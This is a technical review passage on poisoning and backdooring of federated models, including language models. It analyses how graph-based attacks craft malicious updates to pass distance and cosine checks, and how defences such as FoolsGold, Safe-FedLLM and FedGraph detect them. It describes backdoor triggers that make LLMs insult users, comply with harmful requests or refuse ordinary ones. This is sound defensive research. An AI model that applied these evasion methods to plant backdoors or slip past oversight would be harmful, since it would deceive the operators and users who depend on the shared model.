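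Increasing the number of attackers from one to five lowered the average accuracy of clients' models by only about 5% on MNIST, 12% on FashionMNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. According to the text, this test had three honest clients, so five attackers would be a majority. Random noise did more damage than VGAE-MP, but the noisy models were much further from the shared model. The malicious VGAE-MP models were again closer to it than the honest models were. As in 2023, distance was the only test of detectability.

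### Tests against working defences

Several of the same researchers later ran actual defences on much larger networks. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, posed the same constrained problem and pointed to the 2023 attack for its solution. They used 21 honest clients and 3 attackers. The table shows how often each defence flagged a client when the clients trained ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier, on photographs of house numbers:

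| Defence | Attackers flagged, IID | Honest clients flagged, IID | Attackers flagged, non-IID | Honest clients flagged, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROR | 4.7% | 17.3% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 8.0% | 13.1% | 7.0% | 13.3% |
| FAA-DL | 73.7% | 75.1% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Krum on heat maps | 91.0% | 1.3% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| LayerCAM-AE | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

AUROR groups similar updates and rejects small, distant groups, while FAA-DL uses a support vector machine to find outliers. FAA-DL flagged attackers and honest clients at almost the same rate, so it barely distinguished them. Multi-Krum's figures imply that it flagged three of the 24 clients per round. It caught a smaller share of the attackers than the 12.5% expected from choosing three clients at random. This fits the earlier finding that malicious models look more typical than honest ones.

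LayerCAM-AE is Zheng, Yuan and colleagues' own defence. The server feeds a test image to each client's model and makes a heat map of the regions that most influence the model's answer. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each map, and the server treats a map as suspicious if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. The server classes a client as malicious only after the client looks suspicious repeatedly over several rounds.

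With IID data, Multi-Krum caught 8% of attackers when the server compared parameters, while Krum caught 91% when it compared heat maps. The malicious models had ordinary-looking parameters but processed images abnormally. With non-IID data, honest models' heat maps also differed more, and Krum on heat maps caught only about half of the attackers.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar defence, *GradCAM-AE*, with 18 honest clients and 2 attackers. They describe the 2023 attack as a specific case of their threat model. Multi-Krum caught between 3% and 14% of the attackers across two datasets and two networks, while GradCAM-AE caught all of them. The shared model's accuracy was about 70 points lower under FLTrust than under GradCAM-AE. They explain that the malicious models correlate strongly enough with honest ones to pass FLTrust's cosine test. A gap this large is still surprising,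 because FLTrust rescales every update to the same length and only a tenth of the clients were malicious.

At the most uneven data split, GradCAM-AE missed more attackers than at a moderate split, and the shared model's accuracy was 60% rather than 83%. Neither defence was tested against an attacker who knew about the heat maps and tried to make them look normal.

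## Graph-based poisoning of federated language models in 2025 and 2026

Kai Li and Özgür Akan, who had worked on the 2023 attack, joined Hanlin Cai and other researchers to apply the same idea to language models. The group published papers in July and November 2025 on two attacks, both called GRMP (graph representation-based model poisoning), and a third paper in May 2026 on an attack called AugMP.

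| | July 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 6, of which 2 malicious | 7, of which 2 malicious | 7, of which 2 malicious |
| Rounds | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Models | DistilBERT | DistilBERT, Pythia | DistilBERT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 |
| Data | AG News | AG News | AG News, Yahoo! Answers |
| Nodes of the attacker's graph | client updates | model parameters | model parameters |
| Defence on the server | one cosine threshold | none | none |

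The group concludes each time that the malicious updates evade defences based on distance and cosine similarity, but only the July experiment included such a defence.

### The July 2025 test against a cosine threshold

Cai and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, to sort AG News articles into world, sports, business and science. DistilBERT has 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as LLaMA2-7B. The two malicious clients tried to make the shared model misclassify certain financial articles. Their attack success rate stayed below 2% in the early rounds, while they behaved like honest clients, and then jumped to 47%. Overall accuracy stayed between 83% and 86.5%.

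Cai and colleagues report the attack's success rate inconsistently, giving it as 60% in their introduction but describing 47% as the peak when they discuss the results. They also write in one place that the attack evaded detection completely and in another that it did so almost completely.

The server set its cosine threshold each round from the updates it had just received. The malicious updates had average cosines of 0.19 to 0.21 and always stayed above the threshold, so the threshold must have been below about 0.2. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the test accepted updates nearly perpendicular to the reference. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that the malicious updates closely imitated honest ones.

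When a third of the clients are malicious, they can also distort a threshold computed from all clients' scores. Suppose a server flags any client whose cosine similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If four honest clients score 0.9 and two malicious clients score −0.9, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.85. The malicious clients are only 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, so the server flags neither. They would stay at 1.41 however low they scored, as long as the clients within each group had the same score. This may have helped the attackers in July, depending on the formula the server used.

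Cai and colleagues describe the quiet early rounds as a way to build trust. That could help an attacker against a server that keeps a reputation for each client, but a threshold based on the current round's updates doesn't depend on past behaviour.

### Accuracy losses in the later tests

The November attack is untargeted, so its measure of success is lost accuracy. The group divided AG News unevenly among the clients and compared GRMP with two other attacks. One was A Little Is Enough, and the other sent random updates drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the honest ones. The table gives accuracy in percent:

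| Attack | DistilBERT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 89.37 |
| A Little Is Enough | 89.45 | 86.84 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.39 | 86.26 |
| GRMP | 81.69 | fluctuates between 25 and 70 |

Pythia is an open model with 160 million parameters. Guessing among four categories would give 25% accuracy, so at its worst the model did no better than chance. DistilBERT's 92.0% without an attack is the level at which training settled, while the figures under attack are averages over training, including the slow early rounds. The true loss from GRMP is therefore probably somewhat less than 10.3 points.

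A Little Is Enough lowered both models' scores by only about 2.5 points, no more than random noise did. This is partly because the attack's main strength is exploiting defences, and the server averaged all the updates without screening them.

The May 2026 tests added Qwen2.5, a model with about 500 million parameters, and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten categories. The table lists the approximate accuracy loss caused by AugMP, in percentage points. The honest clients' own models also lost accuracy because each client starts every round from the poisoned shared model.

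| Model | Shared model, AG News | Shared model, Yahoo! Answers | Honest clients' models, AG News | Honest clients' models, Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10 | 8.1 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Pythia | 26 | 13 | 22 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5.8 | 11 | 9 | 5.1 |

These figures show no clear trend with model size. Among the shared models, Qwen2.5, the largest, lost the least on AG News, and Pythia lost the most on both datasets. But among honest clients' own models, Pythia lost the least on Yahoo! Answers. In July, Cai and colleagues had argued that malicious updates are easier to hide in models with billions of parameters because the parameter space is so large, but none of the three attack papers tests a model that large.

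A separate set of results on Yahoo! Answers gives different losses for the same three models. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 63.3% for DistilBERT, from 64.0% to 49.1% for Pythia and from 68.3% to 53.9% for Qwen2.5. These losses are 7.6, 15.0 and 14.4 points, compared with 8.1, 13 and 11 in the table. The group does not explain the difference, which could come from averaging over different rounds. Gaps of a few points between attacks or models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

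In the same results, Qwen2.5's accuracy under attack rose from 53.9% to 60.2% when the number of trainable parameters increased from 1.1 million to 34.6 million. DistilBERT's accuracy under attack fell from 63.3% to 52.6% when clients trained the whole model instead of a small LoRA correction. The group attributes the rise to better adaptation by Qwen2.5 and the fall to a stronger attack on DistilBERT. But it measured accuracy without an attack only with the fewest trainable parameters, so it can't separate the effects of the attack from those of training more parameters.

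The May paper also gives two examples of business articles that the poisoned Qwen2.5 misclassified and then explained fluently. In one, MetLife is about to sell an investment unit to BlackRock. The model classified the story as science and technology, and its explanation was that MetLife is acquiring BlackRock, "another technology company". The group takes such answers as a sign that the attack distorts the model's reasoning. But an honestly trained model of this size also makes mistakes and can explain them confidently, and the examples do not include an honestly trained model's answers to the same articles.

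### Plots of distance and cosine

The November and May tests plot each client update's distance from the combined update and the cosine similarity between clients' updates in each round, instead of running a defence. Under GRMP and AugMP, the curves for malicious clients overlap with those for honest ones. Under A Little Is Enough, the malicious updates are much too close to the combined update and much too similar to the others. With Gaussian noise, they are too far from the combined update. The group infers that existing defences would miss its own attacks and could catch the other two more easily.

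The inference is reasonable for a server that applies a fixed limit to exactly these scores, but much weaker for other defences. Krum adds up an update's distances to its nearest neighbours, FoolsGold compares clients' accumulated histories, and FLTrust uses a reference that the attacker never sees. A defence also changes which updates enter the model, and so changes the model that clients start from in the next round. The measured losses come from a server that accepted every update, so they do not measure how much harm the attacks could do while passing a screen.

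Overlapping distance curves can also hide a large difference. Consider the geometry of the ten-update example with seven clients. Five are honest, with deviations of length 1 at right angles to one another. Two are malicious and send the same update, with a deviation of length s at right angles to the honest ones. The malicious updates pull the average towards themselves, so the distances from the average are

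honest: √(40 + 4s²) / 7

malicious: √(5 + 25s²) / 7

The two distances are equal when s = 1.29. The malicious clients can therefore deviate 29% further than honest clients from the direction of honest training without being further from the average. They move the average by 2/7 × 1.29 = 0.37 in their chosen direction. The distance plot would show seven overlapping curves, even though two clients sent identical updates.

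The effect is smaller with fewer malicious clients. Two attackers make up 29% of a seven-client federation and 33% of a six-client one, close to the limits claimed for the older defences. Krum's theorem allows two attackers among seven clients but only one among six, and Bulyan would need 11 clients to tolerate two.

AugMP's scores also match the honest ones partly because the attack is designed to make them match. The attacker looks for the update that does the most damage within a limit on distance and a limit on cosine similarity, and a penalty pulls each score towards its limit. The group assumes that every client knows both limits. A server has no reason to announce them, and if it calculates them from the current round's updates, they don't exist until the clients have sent those updates. The attacker also sees the honest clients' updates before sending its own. The plots therefore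 confirm that an attacker with this information can meet two known limits, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who has to guess them.

AugMP's cosine limit is also odd because, as written, it sets a maximum on the malicious update's cosine with honest updates, whereas most cosine defences reject updates whose cosine is too low. The maximum prevents the update from looking suspiciously similar to honest ones, but an update that points in the opposite direction from all of them would still satisfy it. Only the penalty discourages this, because it applies on both sides of the limit.

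Neither of the competing attacks had a comparable advantage. A random update with the same spread as the honest ones would lie about as far from their average as an honest update does, so the noise used in the comparison must have had a larger spread. A Little Is Enough, by contrast, left most of its permitted distance unused. The Min-Max attack of 2021 would have been a more informative competitor, because it uses all the distance that honest updates allow and needs no graph. Neither comparison included it, so the results do not show whether GRMP and AugMP do more damage because of the graph or because their updates lie further from the honest average.

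### What the ablation isolates

The best evidence for the graph is an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes. The group replaced AugMP's graph-based construction with one based on the average of the honest updates and ran the attack on AG News. The malicious updates' distance from the combined update fell to about 60% below the honest level, and their cosine similarity rose to about 80% above it. With the graph, both scores had been close to normal.

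An update built from an average would show this pattern even if graphs had nothing to do with stealth. Averaging cancels much of what makes clients different, so the result lies near the centre of the group and resembles every member. Suppose any two of the five honest updates have a cosine of 0.4 and all have the same length. Their average then has a cosine of

√((1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5) = 0.72

with each of them, which is 80% higher than 0.4. No one has attacked anything in this example. The replacement construction thus gave the attacker a very conspicuous starting point, and the ablation tests the graph against that starting point in particular.

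Noise alone could correct much of the mismatch, just as private components help attackers pass a two-sided test. A fairer test would compare the graph-based updates with randomly changed updates that have the same distance and cosine similarity. If the graph-based updates still did more damage or passed more defences, the relations in the graph would probably be responsible.

The group also removed AugMP's penalty terms, which directly target distance and cosine similarity, but kept the graph. The malicious distances then ranged from 1.0 to 2.8, while honest ones mostly stayed between 1.7 and 2.3, and the cosine similarities also clearly differed from normal. The graph alone therefore did not keep the updates within the honest range.

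The graph's contribution to the damage is unclear from the reported figures. According to the group, removing the graph reduced the loss of accuracy by about 12% for DistilBERT and 20% for Pythia. If these were percentage points, DistilBERT, which lost 10 points with the graph, would have been two points more accurate under attack than with no attack. The figures therefore seem more likely to be proportions of the original losses. In that case, DistilBERT still lost 8.8 points without the graph, and Pythia lost 20.8 instead of 26, so the graph's contribution would be modest.

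### Two graphs under one name

The group describes all three attacks as exploiting correlations among honest updates. The July attack uses a similarity graph, whose nodes are clients' updates. The attacks from November onward use a parameter graph, as VGAE-MP did.

The two can change independently. The table shows three rounds, each with two clients and two parameters. The cosine between parameters compares the values the clients send for one parameter with those they send for the other.

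| Client A | Client B | Cosine between clients | Cosine between parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (1, 3) | (−3, −1) | −0.6 | 0.6 |

From the first row to the second, the relation between parameters changes but the similarity between clients stays the same. In the third row, client B reverses its update from the second. This changes the sign of the cosine between clients but leaves the cosine between parameters unchanged, because both of B's values change sign and their product stays the same.

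The last comparison holds for any number of clients and parameters. A malicious client that sends the exact opposite of an honest update preserves every cosine in the parameter graph, yet an ordinary cosine test would probably catch it. Preserving correlations among parameters therefore does not guarantee that an update will look honest to a server that compares clients. The results from July are also not evidence about the later attacks' parameter graphs, or the reverse, even though the two 2025 attacks share a name.

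With four honest clients, the July paper's graph has only four nodes and at most six edges per round, so there is little structure to learn unless the attacker pools updates from several rounds. Cai and colleagues also train their autoencoder to increase the error in the rebuilt graph, which changes the pattern of similarities instead of preserving it.

The later graphs have more nodes but still cover little of the model. AugMP's graph includes 500 or 1,000 parameters. In the standard LoRA setting, the three models have between 0.9 and 1.1 million trainable parameters, so the graph covers at most about 0.1% of them. When clients trained all 68.7 million parameters of DistilBERT, the share fell to 0.0015% or less, yet DistilBERT did worst under attack in this setting.

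If all parameters change by similar amounts, the thousand parameters in the graph also account for only about a thousandth of an update's squared length. A distance or cosine measured over the whole update then depends almost entirely on the other 99.9% of parameters. Two overlapping curves of either measure would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the relations in the graph had survived.

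The attacker has little information about each of these parameters either. With five honest clients, it sees five values per parameter in a round, and from these it calculates 499,500 cosines between pairs of parameters. Even if the values were independent random draws, about 28,000 of those cosines would be above 0.8 or below −0.8. Some edges may reflect real relations in the model, but the attacker cannot reliably tell which from one round of five updates.

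In AugMP's equations, the honest updates for the selected parameters form a table with one row per parameter and one column per client. The attack replaces the honest graph's patterns with those of the rebuilt graph, which amounts to rotating the columns, possibly with a reflection. This preserves each column's length and the angle between any two columns, so the rotated updates resemble one another exactly as much as the honest ones did, whatever the autoencoder has learned.

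But the server compares a malicious update with the original honest updates, and the rotation does not preserve those angles. It also alters the relations between parameters that the graph was meant to capture. If the autoencoder rebuilt the honest graph perfectly and the attack used the same patterns for both graphs, the rotation would change nothing. The malicious update would then start as a copy of an honest one, so any harm would have to come from the optimisation that follows. The autoencoder generally can't rebuild the graph perfectly, because the original can contain negative cosines and the decoder produces only values between 0 and 1.

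Before the final optimisation, AugMP preserves the lengths of the honest updates and the angles between them on a small set of parameters, but changes how those parameters vary together. The published tests show that the attacker matched distance and cosine scores under favourable conditions. They do not measure the preserved lengths and angles or the altered joint variation after the optimisation, so they do not show that any higher-order correlation survived.

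Two malicious clients are also too few to test the pattern most relevant to the server, similarity among the malicious clients. In a federation of seven, they form only one of the 21 pairs, so a joint test has only one suspicious similarity to use. Thirty malicious clients would form 435 pairs. AugMP constrains how similar malicious clients are to honest ones, but not how similar they are to each other.

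### Defences run on language models

In October 2026, the group finally ran several established defences together. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, again used five honest and two malicious clients for 50 rounds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, a model from Meta with about 1.2 billion parameters. Their attack limits how far the LoRA weights can move from the current shared model but sets no limit on cosine similarity, and they do not identify it as AugMP. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all rounds:

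| Defence | AG News, Qwen2.5 | AG News, Llama-3.2 | Yahoo! Answers, Qwen2.5 | Yahoo! Answers, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| FLTrust | 87.5 | 90.2 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| FoolsGold | 88.0 | 89.6 | 60.4 | 65.5 |

Li and colleagues' own defence, which looks at groups of related clients, beat the best of these by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The comparison includes no undefended server and no run without attackers, so the accuracies alone do not show how much damage the attack caused or how much each defence prevented.

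On AG News, Multi-Krum accepted malicious clients in some rounds and gave each a weight of about 0.20, the same as an accepted honest client and more than the 0.14 each would have in an equal average of all seven clients. FLTrust also gave malicious clients substantial weights, which overlapped with those of honest clients, especially with Llama-3.2. These results support the view that limited malicious updates can pass both Multi-Krum's distance test and FLTrust's comparison with trusted data.

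FoolsGold, however, reduced both malicious clients' weights to almost zero on both models, using the cosine similarity that the earlier papers describe as inadequate. The difference is that FoolsGold compares clients with one another over many rounds, and two attackers with the same goal are likely to send similar updates. It also wrongly suppressed one of the five honest clients for most of the training.

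Li and colleagues tested a different attack, so they have not shown that FoolsGold would catch AugMP. But AugMP does not restrict the similarity between its two malicious clients, which is what FoolsGold measures. Until someone tests FoolsGold against AugMP, the claim that AugMP evades similarity-based defences in general is unproven.

The other defences also fail against attacks that do not use a graph. In *Safe-FedLLM*, a different group, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), studied malicious clients that train on conversations containing harmful answers and send the resulting LoRA updates. They used Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, far larger than any model in the attack papers, and made 30% of the clients malicious in the main comparison. They sent the shared model harmful requests and used pattern matching to check whether its answers were safe. The table shows the percentage of answers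 that passed, with columns for the different datasets that honest clients trained on.

| Defence | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients, plain average | 90.8 | 84.8 |
| Plain average | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| FoolsGold | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| FLAME | 52.5 | 43.5 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client-level version | 84.4 | 82.1 |

The older defences recovered at most a small part of the lost safety, and on WildChat three of the four did worse than a plain average. A routine quality test would not have revealed the attack either, because with honest clients training on LMSYS-Chat, the model's score for the quality of ordinary answers was higher with malicious clients (3.18) than without them (2.72).

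This aim is different from lowering accuracy on news articles, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, clients that craft nothing can pass Multi-Krum and FLAME, so if a graph-based attack passes them too, that is little evidence that the graph helped. FoolsGold's very different results in the two studies also show that its performance depends heavily on the attack and data.

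Safe-FedLLM classifies each client's update on its own, without using distances between clients or a graph. Before federated training, Tao and colleagues train a linear classifier on labelled benign and malicious updates, using only the changes to the LoRA B matrices in the model's first layer. During training, the server lowers the weight of clients whose updates the classifier labels malicious. The classifier only takes a weighted sum of an update's own coordinates, but in these tests it separated most of the harmful updates, which the older scores had missed.

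Such a classifier learns which directions are harmful from labelled examples, whereas Krum and FoolsGold can only compare the current clients. This helps when an attack resembles the examples but leaves the classifier vulnerable when it does not. Two other versions of Safe-FedLLM did better still on LMSYS-Chat, with 88.9% and 91.9% of answers passing, but they need information from clients beyond the final update. One examines every step of a client's local training, and the other requires each client to train a separate copy of the LoRA weights for inspection. A client willing to send a false update could also falsify this additional information.

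## FedGraph: a defence that reads the similarity graph

Cai and colleagues proposed two defences at the end of their July 2025 attack paper but tested neither. In structural auditing, the server builds a similarity graph of the clients, runs a neural network on it to look for groups of clients with strong ties to one another and weak ties to everyone else, and gives those clients less weight. In semantic auditing, the server checks heat maps of what influences each model's answers, as LayerCAM-AE and GradCAM-AE already do for image classifiers.

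The heat-map method may not work well against backdoors in language models. A backdoored model behaves normally on text without the trigger, so its heat maps may look normal too. By contrast, the attacks in the image tests were untargeted and affected how the models processed ordinary pictures.

FedGraph is a form of structural auditing that Chen and colleagues presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. It takes three simple measurements of each client's place in the graph and does not use a neural network.

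### From graph to fingerprint

In each round, FedGraph computes the cosine between every two updates and joins two clients with an edge if their cosine exceeds 0.8. It then calculates three standard measures of how central each client is:

- Degree is the number of clients joined directly to it.
- Betweenness counts how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others.
- Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of the client's distances to the others, so it is high for a client that can reach everyone in a few steps.

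Suppose B is joined to A and C, which are not joined to each other. B has degree 2 and closeness 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Its betweenness is 1 because the only path from A to C runs through it. A has degree 1, betweenness 0 and closeness 1/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.33.

These three numbers are the client's fingerprint, and they replace the 16.8 million numbers in its update. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLAME, groups clients with similar fingerprints. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, which means at least six out of ten. FedGraph gives zero weight to clients outside the cluster and averages the updates from the rest, giving more weight to those that fit the cluster best.

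In the ten-update example, three attackers that send identical updates have cosines of 1 with each other and form a triangle. Every other pair has a cosine of 0.5, so the seven benign clients have no edges. The attackers have degree 2 and the benign clients have degree 0, so FedGraph keeps the benign clients and removes the attackers. If the attackers share only a component a = 0.5 of their deviations, their cosines are 0.625 and the graph has no edges. All ten fingerprints are then the same, so FedGraph keeps all ten updates and the model moves 0.15 along v, as it would with a plain average.

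### Detection on three language models

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, using ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The malicious clients trained on partly poisoned data and slightly lengthened their updates. The five backdoors had different triggers. BadNets uses one word, MTBA uses any of three words, and CTBA uses three words that must appear together. VPI uses a topic, and Sleeper uses a date.

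The comparison included FLAME and FreqFed. FreqFed treats a client's parameters as a signal and separates coarse patterns from fine detail with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It then clusters the clients by their coarse patterns and keeps the largest cluster. The table shows the percentage of malicious and benign clients that each defence flagged when four attackers tried to make LLaMA2 insult the user:

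| Backdoor | FLAME, malicious | FLAME, benign | FreqFed, malicious | FreqFed, benign | FedGraph, malicious | FedGraph, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.5 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 95.0 | 1.7 |
| VPI | 31.3 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 60.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Sleeper | 13.8 | 50.8 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 92.5 | 3.3 |
| CTBA | 31.3 | 40.0 | 1.3 | 62.2 | 97.5 | 1.7 |
| MTBA | 11.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.5 | 5.0 |

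FedGraph has an average true positive rate of 95.5% and an average false positive rate of 2.33%. Chen and colleagues give FLAME's averages as 15.94% and 49.5%, respectively, although its five individual true positive rates average 19.0%. All these rates come from one task on one model.

FLAME and FreqFed were worse than random because they flagged benign clients more often than malicious ones. Both look for a majority cluster and flag the clients outside it. If four attackers are the most similar clients, a cluster of six is likely to contain all of them and two benign clients. The defence would then flag no attackers and four of the six benign clients (67%), which is close to FLAME's result on BadNets and FreqFed's on CTBA.

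FreqFed has done much better elsewhere. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested it with ten clients on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. FreqFed and Krum both kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. The clients' data was IID, so honest updates were probably similar enough to form the majority cluster. Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on both IID and unevenly split data, but FreqFed only on the uneven split, so their results do not show how much of FreqFed's failure was due to that split.

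The next table gives attack success rates on LLaMA2 in percent, averaged over the five backdoors:

| Attacker's aim | No defence | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 47.2 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 7.2 |
| Insult the user | 68.1 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 61.3 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 6.6 |
| Misclassify film reviews | 71.6 | 76.4 | 67.8 | 40.7 |

Chen and colleagues write that FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%, although it did not do so for the film reviews. But the model gave the attacker's answer to 40.2% of reviews even without a trigger, so the trigger had almost no effect. The figures for harmful requests are harder to interpret because, without a defence, the model answered 44.0% of them when there was no trigger, nearly as many as with one. The attack had therefore weakened the model's refusals in general, and the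 trigger added little.

The best evidence that the graph helps is a test in which Chen and colleagues ran HDBSCAN directly on the updates, after compressing them to the directions of greatest variance. Attack success on the insult task stayed between 25% and 78%, compared with zero for the graph fingerprints. The team did not test FoolsGold, which also penalises agreement between clients but needs no graph, so it is unclear whether the graph works better than a simpler use of the same signal.

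### Few attackers and uneven data

FedGraph relies on attackers resembling each other, so a lone attacker is hard to find. The table gives averages over the five backdoors, in percent. The row for four attackers comes from the insult test above:

| Malicious clients out of ten | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
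| 2 | 85.0 | 7.0 | 15.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 64.7 | 6.3 | 37.9 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 95.5 | 2.3 | 68.1 | 0 |

When only one client was malicious, FedGraph detected it between 30% and 40% of the time, depending on the backdoor. Most backdoors from one client were weak, but CTBA succeeded 37% of the time without a defence. FedGraph cut this to 1% even though it missed the attacker in most rounds, so removing a lone attacker occasionally may be enough.

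With three attackers, FedGraph flagged the clients planting the Sleeper backdoor only 16.67% of the time. The backdoor succeeded 34.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% with no defence. Chen and colleagues do not explain this failure. It may be partly due to chance, since results also vary erratically without a defence, where the VPI backdoor succeeded 36% of the time with two attackers but only 3.8% with three.

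Very uneven data also reduced detection. In the most skewed split, with α = 0.1, FedGraph flagged 56.25% of the clients planting Sleeper and 15% of the benign ones. Averaged over the five backdoors, it flagged 85.25% of malicious clients and 5% of benign ones. Although FedGraph missed some attackers, attack success stayed at or below 1% for every backdoor.

Chen and colleagues made these splits uneven by text length, sorting the training examples into five length categories and giving each client a different mix. The test does not cover clients that differ in subject, language or writing style, and those clients could produce other patterns of agreement.

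Chen and colleagues also write that uneven data make an undefended model more vulnerable, but in their table attack success was lower on the most uneven data (55.9% at α = 0.1) than at α = 100 (72.9%) or with IID data (66.2%). The paper's text gives 61.82% for α = 0.1, which is the table's figure for α = 0.5.

### Scattered and connected honest clients

Chen and colleagues say FedGraph works because malicious updates closely match one another while benign ones are scattered. An earlier abstract on the ICLR website reports the same detection rates but does not mention this contrast. It says other defences fail because language-model updates are large and entangled.

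The contrast holds in only one of the two example rounds for which they print the fingerprints. Each round has four malicious and six benign clients:

| Clients | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, scattered round | 3 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Benign, scattered round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, connected round | 3 | 0 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Benign, connected round | 5 | 0 | 0.64–0.67 |

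In the scattered round, the benign clients have no edges. In the connected round, every benign client is joined to the other five, so all 15 benign pairs have cosines above 0.8. A rule that removed the best-connected clients would remove the benign ones in that round. FedGraph works in both rounds because it keeps whichever fingerprint the majority has. It detects clients whose pattern of connections differs from the majority's, including in ways other than excessive agreement.

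In both rounds, degree, betweenness and closeness carry almost the same information. When the graph consists of separate groups in which every client is joined to every other, a client's degree is the size of its group minus one, and its betweenness is zero. The closeness scores fit better with a common variant for disconnected graphs, which also mainly measures group size, than with the printed formula. The variant gives 3/9 to a client with three neighbours and 5/9 to a client with five. The printed formula does not fit the scores, because it would give 1/3 and 1/5 if each edge had length 1.

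Yet removing betweenness cut FedGraph's average true positive rate from 95.5% to 84.5%, while removing either degree or closeness cut it only to about 91%. A measure that is zero for every client cannot separate them, so either some clients had nonzero betweenness in other rounds or the drop reflects variation between runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that malicious clients form bridges between benign groups, but their published fingerprints show no bridges.

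The clustering could go wrong when honest clients form groups of different sizes. Suppose the four dialect speakers in the ten-update example have pairwise cosines of 0.85. They then have degree 3, the three identical attackers have degree 2, and the other three honest clients have degree 0. No group has six members, but the attackers' fingerprints are closer to those of the dialect speakers than to those of the other honest clients. HDBSCAN would probably group the attackers with the dialect speakers and discard the other three clients. The attackers' share of the average would then rise from 30% to 43%.

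Identical attackers can also go undetected in a connected round. Suppose all deviations in the ten-update example have length 0.42 instead of 1. Any two benign updates then have a cosine of 0.85, as do any benign and malicious update. The three identical attackers have cosines of 1 with each other, but a cosine of 1 creates one edge, just as 0.85 does, so all ten clients have degree 9 and betweenness 0. Only closeness could distinguish the attackers, and only if it accounts for edge strength.

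### Output quality and computing cost

A defence should also leave the model useful. Chen and colleagues measured this partly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens (words or word fragments).

| Method | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 255,749 | 0.0095 |
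| FLAME | 101,118 | 0.0127 |
| FreqFed | 458,927 | 0.0124 |
| FedGraph | 353 | 0.0133 |

FedGraph has the best scores, but all four models look broken. LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so uniform random guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000, which is lower than three of these values. FedGraph's 353 is also very poor, since a model with 7 billion parameters normally scores in the single or low double digits on ordinary English. BLEU measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and all four scores are close to zero.

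Either fine-tuning damaged the models or the measurement did not suit their answers. The table has no row for training without attackers, which would help distinguish these explanations. Its figures therefore show only that FedGraph did less badly than the others, not that it preserves a model's usefulness.

The computation needed to build the graph grows with the square of the number of clients, as it does for other pairwise comparisons, and also with the number of trainable parameters. In a test with 50 clients on LLaMA2-7B, combining the updates took 0.75 seconds per round with FedGraph and 0.11 seconds with plain averaging. A whole round took 3.78 seconds with FedGraph, about 20% longer than the 3.15 seconds with plain averaging.

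Each client trained for only two steps per round in this test. The extra 0.64 seconds does not depend on how long clients train, so its share of the round should shrink with longer training, although Chen and colleagues expect the relative overhead to stay similar. More clients would increase the overhead. If the extra time grew in proportion to the number of client pairs, 1,000 clients would add more than four minutes per round on the same hardware. Chen and colleagues estimate an overhead of only 30–40% at that scale, which would require much longer local training or many comparisons in parallel.

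FedGraph also needs to see every client's update, so it does not work with secure aggregation.

### Attackers who avoid resembling each other

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers who know about FedGraph can make themselves harder to detect only by weakening the backdoor, for example by using fewer clients or less poisoned data. When the poisoned share of malicious clients' data fell from 80% to 20%, attack success without a defence dropped from 74.8% to 28.3%, while FedGraph's true positive rate fell only from 94% to 86.5%. Attackers also could not make up for having few clients by sending much larger updates, because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

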